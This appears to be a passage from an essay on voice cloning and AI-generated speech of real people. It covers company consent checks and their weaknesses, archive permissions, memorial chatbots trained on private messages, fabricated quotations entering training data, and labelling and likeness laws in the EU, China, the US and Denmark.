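Several large companies require spoken consent. OpenAI lets approved customers clone a voice from a sample of up to 60 seconds if the speaker also reads a fixed sentence, which begins "I am the owner of this voice". Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* uses nearly the same sentence. Microsoft has speakers give their name and the name of the company that will use the voice. OpenAI and Microsoft also check that the voice in the consent recording matches the voice in the sample.

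The match shows that the same person made both recordings, but it doesn't identify that person. The name that Microsoft has the speaker state is also only a claim. Someone could also cheat by cloning a person's voice with a less strict product and having the clone read the consent sentence.

ElevenLabs makes this harder for its "professional" clones. An older ElevenLabs page, *Create a perfect digital copy of your voice*, describes a test in which the customer has ten seconds to read aloud a text supplied on the spot. ElevenLabs' *Can I create a Professional Voice Clone of someone else's voice?* says customers can't make a professional clone of another person's voice, even if that person agrees. That person has to make the clone on their own account and share it.

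The three companies' consent sentences don't limit what the voice may say. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* proposes a "voice consent gate", software that won't clone a voice until the speaker has said they agree. A gate like that could also record a purpose, such as "You may use my voice to read my own letters to my family."

All these checks assume that the speaker is alive. Maya's grandmother is dead and can't read out a sentence, so a company that requires one would turn her family away. Without that requirement, a stranger could clone her voice from an old voicemail.

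Some famous people's voices can be licensed. ElevenLabs' *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed* offers voices including those of Richard Feynman, Judy Garland and Thomas Edison. The rights holder reviews each project, and permitted uses can include documentaries, games and advertising. This is much better than cloning a voice without asking. But Edison died in 1931 and could not have had a view on voice cloning, and an estate that approves an advert has approved words its subject never said. A licence should therefore specify whether the buyer may use only the person's own words, and whether the estate sees every line.

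Living people can rent out their clones in ElevenLabs' library and later withdraw them. Withdrawal is immediate unless the owner has agreed to a notice period of three months to two years, with longer periods earning the owner more (ElevenLabs' *What is a notice period?*). Under ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum* (2026), owners can lengthen the period but not shorten it, and customers can keep using speech they generate before it ends. An owner can turn on a filter for prohibited text, but it applies only to customers who add the voice afterwards, so an owner alarmed by what existing customers are generating has less control over them.

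### Testing the checks

In early 2025, the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports tried six voice cloning products and concluded that four of them (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning (*Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*). These four required only a ticked box or a similar declaration before cloning an employee's voice from existing audio, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Descript required a recorded consent statement, which Consumer Reports thought users could easily get around, and Resemble AI also required more than a ticked box.

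ElevenLabs requires a reading test for its professional voice clones, but that test doesn't protect people whose voices are cloned with its cheaper version. When Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent* tested the $5-a-month version, a company spokesperson pointed to the reading test in the professional version, which cost $99.

Speechify did badly again in the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), prepared by law students at UCLA. Speakers are supposed to read a script aloud, but the software accepted any words, and users could skip the script by uploading a file. The testers cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and used the clone to repeat a fake robocall from the 2024 New Hampshire primary. These are allegations by a group that wants regulators to act, but anyone with an account could repeat the test.

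### Testimony archives

Oral historians were asking for written permission long before voice cloning existed. Under the Oral History Association's 2009 principles, interviewers should explain interviewees' rights, get a signed release and honour any restriction the person sets. But people can only restrict uses they can foresee. Nobody interviewed in 1995 would have asked an archive to rule out voice cloning, so an archivist today has to guess whether someone who signed a broad release that year would have agreed to it.

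Testimony has been used as training data for decades. In the MALACH project, which began in 2001, researchers used Shoah Foundation interviews to develop speech recognition for elderly, accented and often distressed speakers. In 2012 the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data, released about 375 hours of these interviews with 784 people. Better speech recognition makes testimony easier to search, which serves the purpose survivors gave it for. The same audio could also be used to train a voice model, but that wouldn't serve their purpose. The Foundation's promise not to alter its interviewees' responses applies to what visitors hear, and doesn't obviously cover either kind of training.

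Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has data terms written with AI in mind. In 2018 about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of Māori speech in ten days for its language tools. Its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, treats the broadcaster as the data's guardian and requires benefits to flow back to the community. The licence doesn't cover speech that companies gather elsewhere. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper on 1,381 hours of Māori speech from the web, and Te Hiku's staff objected that they couldn't tell where the speech came from or who had agreed to its use.

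New consent forms could include separate questions about search tools, general training, cloning and generated speech, and let the speaker name someone to decide after their death. For old interviews, an archive could reasonably allow tools that help people find a passage but refuse cloning, since only cloning can make a survivor appear to say something they never said.

### Other people's messages

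Letters and message histories nearly always involve other people. To fine-tune a chatbot on someone's messages, developers usually pair each incoming message with the person's reply. Suppose the grandmother's sister once texted, "Frank's lost his job again. Don't tell Mum," and the grandmother answered, "Oh love. I won't." Developers can train the model to produce only the reply, but the sister's secret is still in the data. If the family deletes the sister's messages, "I won't" loses its context. Retrieving the original messages is riskier still, because Maya might ask about Frank and get the secret word for word.

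Researchers have faced the problem of permission before. In 2003 an American energy regulator published the emails of about 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. A collection of about half a million messages became standard material for building spam filters and later language models. It included notes from friends and relatives who had never worked at Enron. The curators removed some messages when employees complained, but other researchers already had copies.

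Spitale and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, would limit a memorial chatbot to material that people provided for the purpose and would rule out mining private archives. They say users should know which data the chatbot uses, how the company processed them and who controls them. They point out that someone might be happy for her family to read her diary after she dies, but not for an AI to use it to write new statements in her name.

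They also want permission from "every party implicated", by which they seem to mean the dead person and the chatbot's users. Requiring it from everyone who appears in a box of letters would rule out almost every box, since many of those people are dead or untraceable. That requirement would be excessive for a service that shows Maya a letter her mother already owns, but it is more reasonable for fine-tuning, because nobody can later tell whose words shaped a reply. A family could keep the letters for retrieval only, leave out the other side of each exchange by default, and ask living correspondents about anything sensitive.

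### How invented speech enters the record

Invented speech can also become training data. Suppose a model generates a false quotation, an author prints it, and a reference site cites the book. If a developer then collects both, the next model is trained on the quotation from what look like two sources. The first edition of Rosenbaum's book could start such a chain. A complete chain is hard to document because developers rarely publish their training data, but each step has happened separately.

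Reference works passed on fabricated quotations before chatbots existed. When the composer Maurice Jarre died in March 2009, an Irish student, Shane Fitzgerald, added an invented remark to Jarre's Wikipedia page about hearing "a final waltz" in his head. Wikipedia's editors removed it for lack of a source, but newspapers in several countries had already printed it in obituaries. The newspapers didn't find out until Fitzgerald told them about a month later.

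Models can preserve a mistake for years. Aaron Snoswell and colleagues (2025) traced the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to software that read straight across two columns in scans of 1950s papers. A translation error probably spread it further. The phrase appeared in about 20 later papers, and models from GPT-3 onwards produced it when given the surrounding text.

Archives now get requests for documents that AI systems invented. In December 2025, the International Committee of the Red Cross warned researchers that chatbots were making up references to its archives. The same month, *Scientific American* reported that the Library of Virginia believed chatbots had written about 15% of its emailed questions, some of which cited records that didn't exist. Staff need much longer to establish that a unique letter never existed than to look up a published book.

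Generated speech can most easily outnumber authentic records when the person is a private individual. If Maya's chatbot writes 20 replies a day for a year and the family saves them in the same folder as the 200 recorded answers, 97% of the items in the folder will be generated. A cousin who later builds a new chatbot from that folder will mostly be copying the old one's replies.

Keeping the original data solves only part of this problem. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained language models on earlier models' output, and by the ninth round a prompt about medieval buildings produced a list of jackrabbits. The damage was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original text in every round. But one false quotation among billions of real sentences doesn't make a model less fluent, so nobody would notice the damage. If the model has seen only three sentences attributed to an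 obscure official and one is fake, it may well repeat the fake one.

The simplest remedy is to store the chatbot's replies separately from the originals, which the chatbot should be able to read but not change. Each item should also have a label in the dataset that gives the speaker, the date, whether the words are recorded or generated, and which uses the speaker permitted.

Developers can then exclude anything labelled as generated. They can also filter out known fabrications, which are easy to find by searching for the exact sentence. For example, a public list of the 26 quotations that failed checking in Rosenbaum's book would let developers filter out those quotations.

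Generated text is harder to exclude when it isn't labelled. Robyn Speer stopped updating wordfreq, a dataset of how often people use each word, in 2024 because generated text had made newer web pages unreliable. Its figures end in 2021. A date limit like that throws away a lot of genuine writing, but it works better than detectors that mistake real speech for fake. It would suit Maya's family particularly well, because her grandmother died in 2021 and anything she supposedly said later came from software.

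## Laws on disclosure and consent

Some laws require companies, broadcasters and political parties to tell audiences that content is synthetic. Others give people, and often their heirs, a right to control imitations of their voice and likeness. Meeting one requirement doesn't mean meeting the other, since a studio could clearly label a clone it had no permission to make, or get an estate's permission and not tell viewers the clone is synthetic.

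### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act divides disclosure duties between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. They must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, such as a watermark.

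Deployers must disclose deepfakes directly to the audience. The Act defines a deepfake as images, audio or video made or altered by AI that resemble existing people, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". Deployers must also tell the audience when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated. The Act excludes personal use, so Maya isn't a deployer and can forward an unlabelled clip to her cousin.

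The deployer still has to disclose a deepfake that is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work", but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The exception for text is much wider. A publisher doesn't have to disclose anything if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Rosenbaum's book would probably have qualified, despite its invented quotations.

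These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency rules, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Content in circulation before August needs no mark, although the European Commission recommends adding one where technically feasible. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

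The Commission has also published a code of practice with practical steps for providers and deployers. Independent experts drew it up (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). The code is voluntary, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026).

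Article 50 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to disclose whose words the audience is hearing. A broadcaster could put the label "AI-generated voice" on both a reading of a grandmother's 1974 letter and an invented reply, and comply both times. A voice company might argue that the reading needs no machine-readable mark, since the Act exempts systems that don't substantially alter the user's material. That argument is weak because the audio is new and the software determines how the words are spoken.

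### China and California

China's measures for labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. Services that generate human-like text or imitate voices must add a label that people can see or hear. For audio, this can be a spoken notice or a short-long, short-short rhythm, Morse code for "AI". The services must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for that hidden label and tell users whether content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated.

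These rules impose more duties on platforms than Article 50 does, and they cover ordinary chatbot text. However, a user can request a file without the visible label by accepting responsibility for labelling it. The service then keeps a record for at least six months. The rules also allow the audio signal to play only at the start or end, so an excerpt may not include it.

California's AI Transparency Act requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and supply a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved its start date from January to August 2026, and separate duties for large platforms begin in January 2027. The Act doesn't cover text, and most memorial services are probably too small for it to apply. Another California law, on companion chatbots, has been in force since January 2026 and covers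 typed conversation. It requires operators to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise.

The Chinese and Californian rules depend on whether software made the content. Like Article 50, they do not distinguish between a cloned voice reading a real letter and the same voice reading an invented reply.

### Rights over voice and likeness

| Law | Whose replica it covers | Protection after death | Status in December 2026 |
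|---|---|---|---|
| California, Civil Code section 3344.1 | Dead people whose identity had commercial value | 70 years | Replica rule in force since 2025 |
| New York, Civil Rights Law section 50-f | Dead performers | 40 years | In force since 2021, amended in December 2025 |
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Anyone | 10 years, and longer while commercial use continues | In force since July 2024 |
| Denmark, Copyright Act reform | Anyone | 50 years | Proposed |
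| United States, NO FAKES Act | Anyone | 10 years, renewable up to 70, in the 2025 version | Proposed |

In California and New York, people can leave these rights to someone in a will or sign them over while alive, and otherwise the rights pass to close relatives. In California, relatives who together hold more than half of the interest can decide for everyone, so a family vote could have decided Bourdain's case instead of a half-remembered conversation. Maya's grandmother would probably have no protection there, because her voice had no commercial value.

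California's rule covers digital replicas in films, other audiovisual works and sound recordings. Anyone who uses one without consent owes at least $10,000. The exceptions include news, criticism, satire and parody. Documentaries and biographical works are also exempt, even if partly fictionalised, unless the makers intentionally create "the false impression that the work is an authentic recording" in which the person took part.

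*Roadrunner* predates that condition. Neville wanted audiences not to notice the cloned lines, so a similar film today might lose the exception even though Bourdain wrote every word of them. A film that invented lines for him but clearly labelled the clone could keep it. The rule therefore doesn't prevent a film from misleading viewers about what Bourdain thought, as long as they know the recording isn't authentic.

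As passed in 2021, New York's law applied only when a replica played a fictional character in a scripted work or performed music live. A conspicuous disclaimer could protect the producer, and the law exempted parody, documentaries, biographical works and works of "political or newsworthy value". The December 2025 amendment strengthened the consent requirement.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects any sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the real voice or a simulation. It can also make a company liable for distributing software whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice without permission. A company that offers general voice cloning could argue that its software has many lawful purposes. The exceptions resemble California's, but they apply only as far as the First Amendment's protection of free speech requires.

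Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill to ban sharing AI copies of people on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Under the earlier draft, publishing a realistic imitation of a person's physical characteristics would require that person's consent. Mondaq's *DK proposal to ban digital imitations of personal physical characteristics* lists appearance, voice and movements among these characteristics, so a text written in someone's name would fall outside the ban. The protection would last for 50 years after death, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). Heirs would presumably decide whether to consent during those years.

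The Danish draft would ban only imitations that people might take for real. Mondaq's *The Danish Copyright Act* explains, in discussing the draft's rules for performers, that a clear label lowers the risk of confusion, so disclosure could sometimes exempt a clone from the ban. Private imitations would also stay legal, so a mourner could still use a chatbot at home.

The Danish proposal would allow imitations for satire, parody and social criticism, unless they amount to misinformation that poses serious dangers to others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). It gives authentic words no special treatment, so a sober reading of a real letter in a cloned voice could need consent even when an invented comic speech did not.

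The NO FAKES Act would create the first American federal right over voice and visual likeness. According to Donaldson's *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (2026), it would hold people and companies liable for producing or distributing unauthorised replicas. Platforms would have to remove these replicas, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The 2025 version exempted news, parody and documentaries, subject to a condition about false impressions much like California's.

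The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amended version of the NO FAKES Act on 18 June 2026 (LegiScan, *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, 2026). Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's sponsors, tried to advance it on the Senate floor on 30 September, but Ted Cruz blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

### Grammarly's expert reviewers

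These rules offer little protection against invented text because a digital replica must include a voice or a visual likeness. Older laws about names may offer more, as the dispute over the writing app Grammarly shows.

Grammarly's "Expert Review" tool gave paying users AI-generated comments on their work under the names of well-known writers, including Stephen King, Neil deGrasse Tyson, Steven Pinker and some who had died. None of them appears to have given permission, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*. The investigative journalist Julia Angwin learned from another journalist's reporting that the tool used her name. On 11 March 2026 she filed a proposed class action in federal court in New York against Grammarly's owner, Superhuman Platform (Bloomberg Government's *Grammarly Sued Over Feature Touting Unwitting ‘Expert’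 Feedback* (2026)).

Gizmodo's *Grammarly Allegedly Misappropriated Names of Journalists, Says Class Action Suit* reports that Grammarly withdrew the tool the same day. The claims about its past use are still unresolved allegations. *Grammarly Lawsuit Alleges Software Uses Names of Journalists, Authors* quotes the complaint, which alleges that the company used writers' published work to "craft writing advice that these experts did not give".

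New York has long barred companies from using a living person's name for advertising or trade without written consent. The rule applies even without a cloned voice, so it suits a case about typed comments. Grammarly described the writers as "inspiration", but a comment under King's name in a paid product looks like a service he agreed to provide. A teacher may still explain what a student could learn from King's novels.

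Protection for dead writers is patchier. New York protects names and likenesses for 40 years after death, but only for people who lived in the state when they died and whose identity had commercial value. Even a successful claim concerns permission more than the accuracy of the attribution. If Angwin had licensed her name to Grammarly, the software could have lawfully generated the same comments even though she had not made them.

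### Three situations under these laws

Suppose a museum plays a survivor's filmed answer, a documentary uses a cloned voice to read a dead author's letter, and a political party posts a realistic video of a dead politician endorsing its current candidate.

| Situation | Disclosure under Article 50 | Consent | What the audience may still not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A survivor's recorded answer chosen by software | Possibly a notice that visitors are dealing with AI, but no label on the footage | The survivor's signed release | Which question he was answering |
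| A dead author's letter in a synthetic voice | A deepfake notice, in a lighter form if the film is evidently creative | The owner of the letter's copyright and, in some places, the heirs for the voice | That she never read it aloud |
| An invented political statement | A deepfake notice | The heirs in some places, nobody in others | Whether she ever held that view |

Replica laws mostly don't apply to a museum that replays a survivor's recorded answers, because the survivor really gave them. California's definition of a replica also covers genuine performances if someone has materially altered their "fundamental character", but a clip played in full is unlikely to qualify. Tennessee protects real voices too, so the survivor's release still matters there. None of these laws requires the museum to show the question the survivor was originally asked.

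A documentary that presents a person's letter in her own voice may need one permission for the words and another for the voice. Copyright in a letter normally belongs to the writer and then to her heirs, even if someone else owns the paper. In the EU and the United States, it usually lasts for 70 years after her death. If the producer has a model invent a letter instead, there are no words of hers to license, so fabricated speech can be legally easier to clear than authentic speech.

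The party's video is the most misleading of the three, but in much of the United States the politician's family might have no good claim against it. American law generally doesn't let relatives sue for defamation of the dead, and replica laws often exempt political work or protect only people whose identities had commercial value. Denmark's bill would give the family a stronger case, since the video is neither satire nor criticism. A living politician could use her publicity rights and, if the words damaged her reputation, sue for defamation.

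The party could avoid most of these rules by publishing the same false endorsement as text, which would also cost much less to produce. Article 50 requires disclosure of AI-generated text on public matters, but not if a press officer reviews the statement and takes editorial responsibility for it. The text would not be a digital replica either, because it doesn't reproduce a voice or a face.

### Free expression

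Some senators on the committee that approved the NO FAKES Act had doubts about it. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that Cruz and two other Republicans raised First Amendment concerns, while Democrat Alex Padilla pointed to the burden on platforms.

Critics have long invented words for powerful people, rarely with their consent. In 1983 *Hustler* magazine printed a fake interview in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. The US Supreme Court ruled for the magazine in 1988 because nobody could reasonably have taken the interview as fact. In 2018 a California court rejected the actress Olivia de Havilland's suit over a television drama about her, holding that a person portrayed in such a work "does not own history".

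Critics of broad replica rights fear that the written exceptions won't protect satire and parody in practice. A platform that faces liability has good reason to remove a video before its maker can argue that it is parody. Heirs could also use a right that lasts for decades to shield a dead politician from ridicule. Stampe concedes that it will be difficult to decide what counts as satire and would leave disputes to the courts, which may not rule until long after the video has stopped being topical.

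Labelling rules can restrict speech. In 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody video that used a clone of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her presidential campaign. California then passed a law against deceptive election content that allowed parody only with a large label. A federal judge blocked most of the law within weeks, noting that the label would have filled the whole screen of a video like Kohls's, and struck the law down in 2025.

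Supporters of replica rights reply that these laws restrict counterfeits rather than opinions. Kohls could have hired an impressionist, and the party could quote its politician's real words. Blackburn argues that AI should not give scammers "a free pass to exploit someone's voice and visual likeness without permission" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026)). The Supreme Court also accepted that performers have some control over their performances when, in 1977, it let a human cannonball sue a television station that had broadcast his entire act.

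The reply is convincing for clones that pass as real recordings, because they give the audience false evidence. It is weaker when everyone knows the voice is synthetic, since nobody is deceived. The cannonball case doesn't help much with labelled clones either, because the station broadcast a real performance. People may still object to a labelled clone on grounds of dignity, as Bernice King did over the videos of her father. Stampe found it a violation to see a photograph she had taken of herself turned into a video of her speaking, whether or not the word "satire" appeared at the end.

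That complaint deserves more weight from a living person, who has to live with the imitation, than from an heir 50 years later. Lawmakers could give living people broad control over realistic replicas of themselves, with firm exceptions for satire and news, and give heirs a narrower right to stop advertisements and fakes that pass as authentic. The dead politician's family could then have the party's endorsement video taken down, but not a satirical sketch in which her ghost criticizes the candidate.
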